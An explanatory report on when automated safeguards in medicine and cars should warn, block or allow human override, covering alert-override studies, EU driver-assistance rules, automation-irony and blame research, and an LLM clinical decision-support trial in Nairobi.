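Two newer reviews, both from 2025, offer little guidance on when a hospital should turn a warning into a block, because they deal with alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that randomized trials supported only alerts that interrupt the user, and it cites treatment delays from a near hard stop as a reason for caution. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* covers attempts to discourage care such as unnecessary scans and antibiotics. Of its 28 studies of alerts, 12 had favourable results, and the rest either had mixed, null or worse results or did not test for significance.

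### Between a warning and a block

A hospital doesn't have to choose between an alert that anyone can click past and a block that nobody can lift.

The mildest addition is a required reason. Giving one takes little time, but users can enter something meaningless, like the "CCCC" in the Saudi logs. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested an alert that clinicians had to answer before going on. It appeared when they ordered anti-inflammatory painkillers together with warfarin, while the control group got a commercial alert that needed no answer. Clinicians in both groups gave up the order after only about a quarter of the alerts. Requiring an answer seems to have added nothing, although the trial tested only one drug pair.

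Requiring a second person's authorization is stricter. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that a clinician can pass only after a significant further step, such as consulting a pharmacist or medical specialist. The person consulted may know more about the drug, but the consultation takes time, and the delays in Strom's trial happened even though clinicians could call the pharmacy.

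The second person also has to check the order without assuming it is right. At UCSF that person was a pharmacist who had just asked for 160 mg, so he had every reason to expect the new order to be correct. A better check might have made him enter the number of tablets he expected before he saw the number on the order. He would presumably have typed "1", and the software could have blocked the mismatched order.

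An emergency bypass lets the clinician go ahead at once and has someone review the decision afterwards. This suits a resuscitation, when even a short call may take too long. But staff may start using the bypass whenever the normal route is slow, and if nobody reads the records, it becomes another soft stop. A hospital can reduce that risk by offering the bypass only where a delay of minutes could harm the patient. It could also let doctors bypass interaction alerts but not the limit on enormous doses, because a mistake in the units is no less dangerous in an emergency.

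### A speed warning that returns at every start

Drivers can't stop to consult someone, as clinicians can with a pharmacist, so a car's safeguards have to rely on resistance, defaults and brief interventions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires motor vehicles to have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs, signals or map data and alerts the driver when the vehicle is exceeding it. The alert can come through the accelerator, for instance a pedal that pushes back, or through some other form of feedback.

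EU law makes this a soft stop. The system must not affect the driver's ability to go faster than the prompted speed, so a driver who feels the pedal push back can press through it. The driver must also be able to switch the system off, but it must turn back on each time someone starts the vehicle.

The reset limits how long one decision lasts. A driver who switches the system off on Monday because it misread a sign has to decide again on Tuesday, and anyone who borrows the car starts with the system on. The UN rules for Level 2 assistance instead require the system to be off at each start. The difference makes sense because a car should not begin steering for a driver who hasn't asked it to, whereas a speed warning leaves the driver in control.

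The EU makes emergency braking and emergency lane keeping harder to switch off. The driver has to disable them one at a time, through a sequence of actions, and both turn back on the next time the car starts. The driver must still be able to override either system while it is acting.

Allowing drivers to exceed the speed limit probably leads to more deaths. In *Intelligent speed adaptation* (2005), a modelling study for Britain, Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate predicted that fitting every vehicle with a limiter that drivers could not override would reduce injury crashes by 20% and fatal crashes by 37%. A limiter that drivers could turn on or off as they liked would prevent roughly half as many.

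However, the model is more than twenty years old, and its optional version differs from the EU's, which turns on automatically and may only give a warning. A limiter also needs the correct speed limit. If it applied a side road's 30 km/h sign to a motorway, a driver who could not override it might be slowed to 30 km/h in front of a lorry. Where every road has a speed limit, a fixed cap well above the highest one would avoid that danger, because the car would not need to read any signs. But the cap would stop only the most extreme speeding, and not, for example, someone driving past a school at 60 km/h.

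### When the driver presses the wrong pedal

Letting drivers override the system by pressing the accelerator works only if they mean to press it, and some drivers press it when they want to brake. A mistaken full press produces much the same sensor readings as a deliberate one, and a driver who thinks her foot is on the brake may press harder as the car speeds up.

Acceleration control for pedal error uses sensors to detect objects in front of and behind the car. If the driver suddenly presses the accelerator with an obstacle in the way, the system holds back the power. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal.

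UN Regulation No. 175 sets the rules for approving these systems and came into force on 23 June 2025. The treaty record from the United Nations (2024) lists 59 parties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 11 January 2026 extended the regulation to vans and added more test scenarios. These include sudden acceleration while the car is creeping forward, as EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention* explains.

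The regulation sets out how a system gains approval, and countries decide separately whether to make such systems compulsory. Japan will require pedal-error control on new models of passenger cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028. In 2026, work was under way on a global technical regulation, a type of UN rule that countries outside the approval system can adopt. The papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* include an analysis of Korean cases and tests by Canada's transport ministry.

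Like the dose limit, pedal-error control blocks something people hardly ever do on purpose, in this case accelerating hard into a nearby obstacle. But a driver trapped between the barriers of a railway crossing may have to drive through one of them, and the system could cut the power because it detects the barrier.

EVKX therefore recommends a deliberate override, and warns that drivers may disable the function if it keeps interfering with normal manoeuvres. The override has to be a different action from the original mistake. Pressing the accelerator harder is a poor choice, because a panicking driver may already be doing that. Releasing the pedal and pressing it again would be better, since someone who believes she is braking has little reason to let go.

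### Blocks and unforeseen cases

A general objection to blocks is that the person who writes one can't foresee every situation in which it will apply. The railway crossing is one example, and Strom's four patients are good evidence for the objection. The interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic is real, but the researchers' block still delayed treatment for people who needed it.

Supporters of limits reply that hospitals and carmakers can block only actions that are almost never justified. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was a poor candidate for a block, because some patients need both drugs and their doctors can manage the risk with blood tests. An order for a 38-tablet dose is a much better candidate. Even if blocking a correct order did a hundred times as much harm as allowing a wrong one, blocking would do less expected harm as long as fewer than about one in a hundred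 such orders were correct.

It can be hard to know which actions are almost never justified, though. A single dose of 100 units of insulin would be dangerous for most patients. But doctors treat severe poisoning from calcium-channel blockers, a group of heart and blood pressure drugs, with a first insulin dose of about one unit per kilogram, then more every hour. The dose in the near miss could therefore be correct for a patient who weighs 100 kg, and an absolute limit would block it when the patient has very little time. If an intensive care doctor or poisons specialist could lift the limit immediately, this patient could get the dose and the hospital would still catch a doctor who had misread a label.

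A list of blocks that starts out sensible can also grow too long. After an accident, it's easier for a hospital to add a hard stop than to argue for removing one, and each new block gives staff another reason to look for a way around the system. Somebody therefore has to read the refused orders, find out what happened to those patients and have the power to remove the block. In Philadelphia the review board did this, and it ended the trial because of what happened to four patients.

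## The case that override rights leave people responsible without control

Some critics doubt that people can really use the power to override, which supporters and opponents of override rights both assume. A doctor with a long queue, or a driver whose car has steered faultlessly for months, is allowed to overrule the system but has little chance of spotting its mistake. That person still takes the blame if something goes wrong. These critics argue that the right to override often protects the company that built the system or the institution that bought it more than the patient or the road user.

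### The ironies of automation

Engineers often automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the work left to people more difficult. Her examples came mostly from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

The argument begins with how designers divide the work. They automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Designers don't select these remaining tasks to suit what people do well.

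Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long time only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

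An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

People can't realistically watch an automated system closely enough to be ready to step in. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on something that hardly ever changes for only about half an hour. An alarm can alert them instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

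Finally, the company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to approve a decision if it wasn't good enough to make it.

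She did suggest partial remedies, such as having operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, practise on simulators and work with systems whose failures are obvious. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that training, procedures and design can add to the problems they are meant to solve. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

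The argument fits better when automation takes over more of the work. A doctor who dismisses a drug-interaction alert has still chosen the drug herself, so she stays in practice, but a radiologist whose software reads most of the scans may get out of practice. Many drivers who use assistance on motorways still steer by hand in town, and a road gives them more to look at than a dial that barely moves. The half-hour limit therefore may not hold for driving, where experiments on drivers taking back control are better evidence.

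### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on "Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room,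 and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. American news reports concentrated on the crew's mistakes. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on its A330s, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

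Elish also describes how certification can place the blame on the pilot in advance. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the takeover then fails, only the pilot is officially considered to have failed.

Two famous accidents can't show how often operators take unfair blame, and the cases differ in how much control people had. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall. She also gives a counterexample in which the manufacturer took the blame, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s. Because of a software error, it gave massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. These overdoses became public only after months of inquiries, and Elish thinks operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicized accident,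 before anyone has established the causes. Her article is about public perceptions of blame, which may differ from how courts divide liability.

### How a human check can excuse a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Another 14 emphasize human discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

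The first of Green's two claims about these policies is that people mostly can't do the checking. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did overrule their software, but often to detain defendants it had recommended for release. Some of those judges may have understood the score and wanted to take less risk. That explanation fits less well with another finding Green cites, that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

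Second, he claims that the promise of a human check leads people to accept faulty systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. The county argued that the tool had few if any unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could still decide how much weight to give them.

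In these examples, officials and judges defend the software by pointing to the power to override it. The examples don't show that anyone would have abandoned the software without that defence, so the second claim is plausible but harder to prove.

A doctor's check can leave patients worse off if it leads a hospital to accept a less accurate system. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital would accept a system that makes 20 errors per 1,000 cases if it ran alone. Because a doctor will check the output, the hospital instead buys one that makes 40. If the doctor catches a third of the errors and adds none, about 27 remain, compared with 20 from the better system and no doctor.

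### A hundred approvals and a car that rarely errs

In another invented example, a clinic's software drafts 100 recommendations a day for repeat prescriptions and follow-up tests, and two of them are wrong. Checking one properly against the patient's record takes three minutes, so checking them all would take five hours. The doctor has half an hour, enough to check ten, and a button that approves the whole batch. If the wrong recommendations look like the others, she will catch about one error in ten, while her name goes on all 100 approvals. Sorting the list to put the software's lowest confidence scores first might help her find more, but errors with high scores would be at the bottom.

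In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues discuss "human in the loop" arrangements, in which a person reviews an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. According to the summary that Neil Pakenham-Walsh (2026) posted on HIFA, a global health forum, they argue that these arrangements reassure people more than they protect patients, partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning the output.

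Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a commentary that sets four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The doctor with 100 approvals has the authority and can reject any of them, but she doesn't have the time. Rules about authority and technical means wouldn't give her the extra four and a half hours she needs. Europe's AI Act, for example, will require hospitals to put qualified staff in charge of each high-risk system. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, these people must have the authority and technical means to deactivate it.

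Even with enough time, a doctor may feel pressure to agree. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons for skipping a biopsy, reassuring the patient and facing liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The specialist has real control over the decision, but overriding takes more work and carries more personal risk than agreeing.

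A driver supervising a car that rarely errs has a different problem, because she gets no practice at stepping in on most trips. Suppose the car makes one dangerous steering mistake every 20,000 km, and she drives 15,000 km a year with assistance on. She will have to correct such a mistake about once every 16 months, and each uneventful trip gives her a reason to relax. When the mistake comes, she may have a second to respond, whereas the operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves at least a quarter of an hour to get ready.

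In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had a safety driver, whose job was to monitor it and take over in an emergency. Video showed her glancing down before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and refused to rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later found that Uber's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian. They also found that the safety features built into the car, a Volvo, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Those features might have stopped the car in time. The driver may well have been careless, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, without the car's built-in safety features as backup.

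Some cars avoid part of this problem by continuing to assist while the driver steers. This keeps her more involved in the driving, and Bainbridge thought that only someone actively controlling a process could be ready to take it over.

### What the critics propose

Green wants agencies to publish evidence, before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. An agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved its case.

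Hospitals can already do part of this through silent deployment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes this as running a system on real cases without showing its output to anyone treating the patients. The hospital then compares the output with what happened. This tests the software but not the doctors' supervision of it. To test the supervision, a hospital could mix known errors into simulated cases and count how many its doctors catch while working at their normal speed. Planting errors in live work would endanger patients, and Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system when someone artificially raises its failure rate.

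Other critics want to move responsibility away from the person using the system. The *Lancet* viewpoint proposes shifting liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, observes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that regulators, accreditation laboratories and hospitals can do some of the checking, but much of it falls to individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he wants policymakers to rely less on them.

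For cars, the equivalent would be to hold the maker responsible while the system is in control. That is hard to apply to assisted driving, because Level 2 rules count the person as the driver even when the car is steering. A rule based on what the car was doing would be fairer, but it would also have to cover the seconds after a disengagement. Otherwise, a carmaker could escape responsibility by having the car hand over control just before a crash. Such a rule might also give drivers less reason to pay attention.

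The strictest remedy is not to deploy the system. Green would bar governments from using an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a person checking it. Bainbridge said that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge said, nobody should build the process. Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme after deciding it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing difficult situations back to a driver.

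### Catching some of the errors

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a poor check may still be better than none, since a doctor who catches only one error in ten still protects a patient. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County that found staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

That reply holds only if people correct more harm than they cause. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes studies in which physicians frequently dismissed accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform people who use the same systems. But those tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice, so the results are weak grounds for removing the doctor from a ward where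 records are incomplete and someone has to examine the patient.

Elish's two accidents support opposite conclusions about whether people should be able to overrule automation. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps would have kept running if the operators had been unable to shut them off. On Flight 447, the automation had lost the airspeed readings it needed to fly, so somebody had to take over. A hospital or carmaker therefore needs evidence of how the system behaves when its sensors or data fail, as well as its average accuracy, before it removes the person.

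The critics' argument is also compatible with keeping the power to override. Green opposes governments relying on automated judgments alone. A car can keep its brake pedal without its maker counting on the driver to catch every mistake, and a doctor can keep the right to reject a recommendation without having to guarantee that all the others are correct. The argument is strongest against treating the override as proof that a system is safe, or as a reason to blame whoever failed to use it.

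### Where the three positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- How often are overrides right? People who want clinicians and drivers to have the last word expect local knowledge to justify many of them. Supporters of limits expect almost none to be right for certain actions, such as ordering 38 tablets at once.
- Do people notice the system's errors in time? If they usually do, the critics' case loses much of its force. If they don't, a right to override protects few people, however sound their judgment would have been with more time.
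- Does it help to know how the system works? Many policies on "meaningful" oversight assume that it does, and Green doubts that it is enough.
- Who pays when an override causes harm, or when someone fails to override? Doctors' organizations use their members' responsibility as an argument for giving them control, whereas the critics would move the responsibility to whoever already has the control.
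- Who sets the rules and audits the records? A hospital that investigates its own overrides may find faults in its software, but it may also prefer to find fault with its staff.

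## How often clinicians are right to override alerts

Supporters of override rights guess that *q*, the share of overrides that are right, is high, while supporters of limits guess that it is low. Researchers have been estimating *q* for medication alerts since about 2000, mostly by reviewing the charts of patients whose doctors dismissed a warning. Their estimates range from almost none to almost all, depending on the alert and the reviewers' criteria.

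### What goes into an override rate

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but an older review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reports a similar range for medication alerts of all kinds, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

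Some of the spread comes from what researchers count as an override. A doctor may cancel an order when the alert appears and enter the same order again an hour later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counts this as an override if the patient gets the identical prescription within 48 hours, because many of the doctors who seemed to accept an alert then re-entered the order. In its previous study, the same team looked only at what happened when the alert fired, so it would have counted those doctors as complying.

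Override rates also vary by setting. One study in the 2020 review found that doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. For alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with weak kidneys, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports an override rate of 78.2%, higher than earlier studies found in hospital wards and emergency departments. It suggests that outpatients tend to be older and have chronic diseases. Many of the overridden orders were for blood pressure and diabetes drugs, which patients often take for years.

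Hospitals also choose which alerts to show. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many unimportant drug interaction warnings, but prescribers still accepted only 40% of the 24,849 that remained.

### Kidney warnings and duplicate drugs

Nanji and colleagues carried out the best-known study of whether outpatient overrides were appropriate. Between January 2009 and December 2011, prescribers using the software they studied overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (52.6%). Reviewers from medicine, pharmacy and nursing judged a sample of these overrides and found about half appropriate.

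They used separate criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, published research and clinical experience. In studies like this one, reviewers usually start with the reason the prescriber gave and look for support in the chart. For example, if a doctor overrode an allergy alert because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, the earlier prescription should be on record.

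The results varied greatly by alert type. The first two columns of figures come from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, and the last is calculated from them, assuming the sampled overrides were typical.

| Type of alert | Alerts that prescribers overrode | Overrides that reviewers found appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
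| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Age-based suggestion | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney dosing | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. Reviewers agreed with nearly all of the allergy overrides but hardly any of the kidney overrides, so a hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference.

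A duplicate-drug warning is easy to check because the doctor usually knows whether she meant to prescribe two strengths of the same tablet or is switching the patient from one drug to another. If the duplicate was a mistake, she can cancel the order. A kidney warning takes more work to check, since she has to look up a laboratory result and perhaps recalculate a dose for a patient who seems well. That may be why so many prescribers kept to the dose they knew.

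If 12% of overrides of kidney alerts are right, allowing them lowers expected harm only when blocking a right override does more than seven times as much harm as allowing a wrong one. If 92% of overrides of allergy alerts are right, blocking them lowers expected harm only when allowing a wrong override does more than eleven times as much harm as blocking a right one. That is possible for some drugs, because a severe allergic reaction can kill within minutes.

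These percentages should not be applied to other hospitals, though. In Nanji and colleagues' later study of inpatients, which used data from 2009 to 2012, clinicians overrode 46.2% of alerts overall. Reviewers judged 98% of the duplicate-drug overrides and 96.5% of the allergy overrides appropriate, close to the outpatient figures. But they judged 62% of the interaction overrides appropriate, five times the outpatient figure.

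A difference between inpatients and outpatients can't be the whole explanation. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also covers outpatients in 2009 to 2011 and reports almost the same override rate for interaction alerts as the first Nanji study, but its reviewers found 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. If anything, its sample should have had a lower share of appropriate overrides, because the researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

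The most likely cause is that the studies used different criteria. Within each study the reviewers agreed closely, scoring 0.84 or more on kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But a high kappa only means that the reviewers applied the same rules in the same way, so two panels can each be consistent and still disagree about whether "will monitor" is a good enough reason to prescribe a risky drug combination.

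### What happened to the patients

Of the 158 overrides that the reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found inappropriate, 34 raised the patient's risk of serotonin syndrome and 26 raised the risk of heart damage. Most patients exposed to these risks come to no harm.

In a 2018 study, Wong and colleagues looked for actual harm from overrides in intensive care, where patients take many drugs and staff watch them closely. They collected overrides from July 2016 to April 2017. Doctors overrode more than 90% of the interaction, dosing and kidney alerts. A clinical pharmacist judged 82% of the interaction overrides and 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 43.9% of the dosing overrides. Inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine).

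Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* examined harm of this kind, and the review lists an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five. This is good evidence that the reviewers' criteria for inappropriate overrides track real risk to patients, but weaker evidence that the overrides caused the injuries, because none of the studies assigned overrides at random. Doctors may make more bad overrides when they are hurrying to treat a deteriorating patient, and such patients suffer more drug injuries however the doctor responds to the alert.

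Reviewers nearly always rejected overrides of kidney alerts in outpatient clinics, but nearly always found them acceptable in the intensive care study. One reason may be that intensive care doctors can deliberately give a patient in septic shock a full first dose of an antibiotic and adjust later doses. But an earlier intensive care study, with data from 2009 to 2011, found only 27% of kidney overrides appropriate, so the setting alone doesn't determine whether an override is appropriate.

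### What the chart leaves out

A reviewer who reads a chart weeks later knows things the doctor didn't, such as the next day's blood test, and may judge the override more harshly or kindly because of it. The reviewer also doesn't know what the doctor learned but didn't write down. If a patient said she had stopped taking one of the two drugs in an interaction alert, and the doctor didn't record it, the override looks careless.

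An override can be appropriate and still lead to harm. If a patient who has tolerated a drug combination for years has a bleed next month, overriding the alert was still a reasonable decision. Similarly, when a doctor ignores a kidney warning without good reason, the override is inappropriate even though the patient will often be unharmed.

Studies that review only overrides also leave out the alerts that doctors obeyed. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors override 60 of 100 alerts and cancel the order in response to the other 40. If 40 of the 60 overrides were appropriate, the researchers report that doctors were right two-thirds of the time. But if 15 of the cancelled orders were sound, 15 patients went without a drug they needed because a doctor trusted a bad alert, and the researchers did not count them. Including the accepted alerts could therefore make the software look worse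 and the doctors look too obedient.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Physicians on site saw and treated the same patients, then assessed the plans without knowing which ones came after the feedback. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. Few researchers studying medication alerts have tried this design, perhaps because a physician must also see every patient.

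### Is alert fatigue the cause?

To find out whether alert fatigue explains inappropriate overrides, researchers need to distinguish prescribers who ignored a warning because of alert fatigue from those who read it and misjudged it.

Ray and colleagues look at whether override rates vary by alert type to judge whether prescribers are tiring of alerts in general. In Nanji's outpatient results, the rates ranged from under 30% for alerts about duplicate drugs to 85% for alerts about substitutes. Ray and colleagues therefore suspect that prescribers underestimated interaction warnings in particular, perhaps because the warnings were badly designed.

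However, this test may wrongly rule out fatigue, because prescribers could tire of one kind of alert and not another. If interaction warnings had been useless for months, a doctor might click through them unread but still stop for a duplicate-drug warning. Fatigue would then also produce override rates that vary by alert type.

Other evidence doesn't settle the question either. Ray and colleagues report that earlier studies found an inconsistent, nonlinear relationship between the number of alerts and how often clinicians accept them, whereas a simple fatigue theory predicts that acceptance falls steadily as alerts increase. One of the reviews they examined proposes combining the rate of inappropriate overrides with a separate measure of mental workload, which would at least show whether clinicians were overloaded when they made bad decisions. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent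 measure of fatigue in the studies they reviewed.

The right remedy depends on why doctors override alerts. If false alarms have worn them out, a hospital should show fewer false alarms. If doctors read the warning but underrate the danger, showing fewer alerts may do little good and could suppress some correct ones. In that case, Ray and colleagues suggest making the severity of the interaction clearer.

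### Removing, ranking and filtering alerts

Hospitals that want fewer interruptions can delete an alert, rank alerts so that only the most serious interrupt the doctor, or filter them using facts about the patient. Eighteen of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan's review dealt with ways to reduce alert fatigue. The common approaches were to sort interactions by severity or clinical relevance, and to take the patient's details and laboratory results into account.

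Whether patients come to less harm as a result is mostly unknown, because only five of the 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. A hospital can nearly always lower its override rate by deleting the alerts that doctors override most, but this makes patients less safe if the deleted alerts include kidney warnings like those in Nanji's clinics.

The 2020 review recommends starting with duplicate-drug, allergy and formulary alerts (which propose a substitute), because reviewers found a large share of the overrides of these alerts appropriate. This makes sense for allergy alerts but less sense for duplicate-drug alerts. Prescribers in Nanji's clinics overrode only about 29 of every 100 duplicate-drug alerts. Removing these alerts would have spared prescribers those 29 interruptions, but it would also have removed the 71 alerts they acted on, many of which presumably flagged real mistakes.

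Filtering suits allergy alerts better. Doctors often override them because the patient has since taken the drug safely or because the allergy on record is wrong. Software could check for safe use and suppress the alert, and it could prompt the doctor to correct a wrong record so that the alert doesn't come back. Kidney warnings might improve most if the software calculated and offered the adjusted dose, which would make following the advice as quick as ignoring it.

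Filtering alerts doesn't necessarily reduce override rates by much. The Harvard-affiliated practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had filtered their alerts, yet prescribers overrode 60% of the remaining ones, and nearly a third of the sampled overrides were inappropriate.

### Red, yellow and green in Nairobi

Rule-based alerts cover only the combinations listed in a table. Software built on a large language model can read the doctor's notes and flag almost anything in them, so its alerts could be more relevant, but it can also make mistakes about many more things.

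Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has used both. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added rule-based reminders for some common conditions, and within a year adherence to guidelines rose from about 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the time, so not all of the rise can be attributed to the reminders. They were also little help when a patient's problem fell outside the rules.

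Its newer system, AI Consult, sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes certain parts of the record. A green tick means the model flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a soft stop that pops up over the record. The clinician must view and acknowledge it before going on, but can then leave the plan as it is.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

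*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda spent months adjusting when the alerts appeared. At first the software showed red whenever a patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were reasonable, but satisfying them would have required officers to take far longer histories than was usual at the clinics, so Penda relaxed the threshold, keeping red for missing vital signs. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert made the software check the half-written note again, which produced another red alert, and the cycle repeated.

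Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the reported figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

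During the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, both in relative terms. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so the errors that remained far outnumbered those the tool prevented.

The study's closest measure to an override rate is the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check on any part of the record was still red. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% among clinicians both with and without the tool, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda then fixed some delays and began a coaching campaign, in which managers sent each clinician their own rate and its rank among their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

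Penda's campaign probably persuaded some officers to take good advice more seriously. But when managers monitor the colour of the screen, clinicians can also turn it green by adding a line to the notes, whether or not the patient's care changes. Clinicians with the tool did write longer notes, and the raters saw only the notes, so some of the measured improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care.

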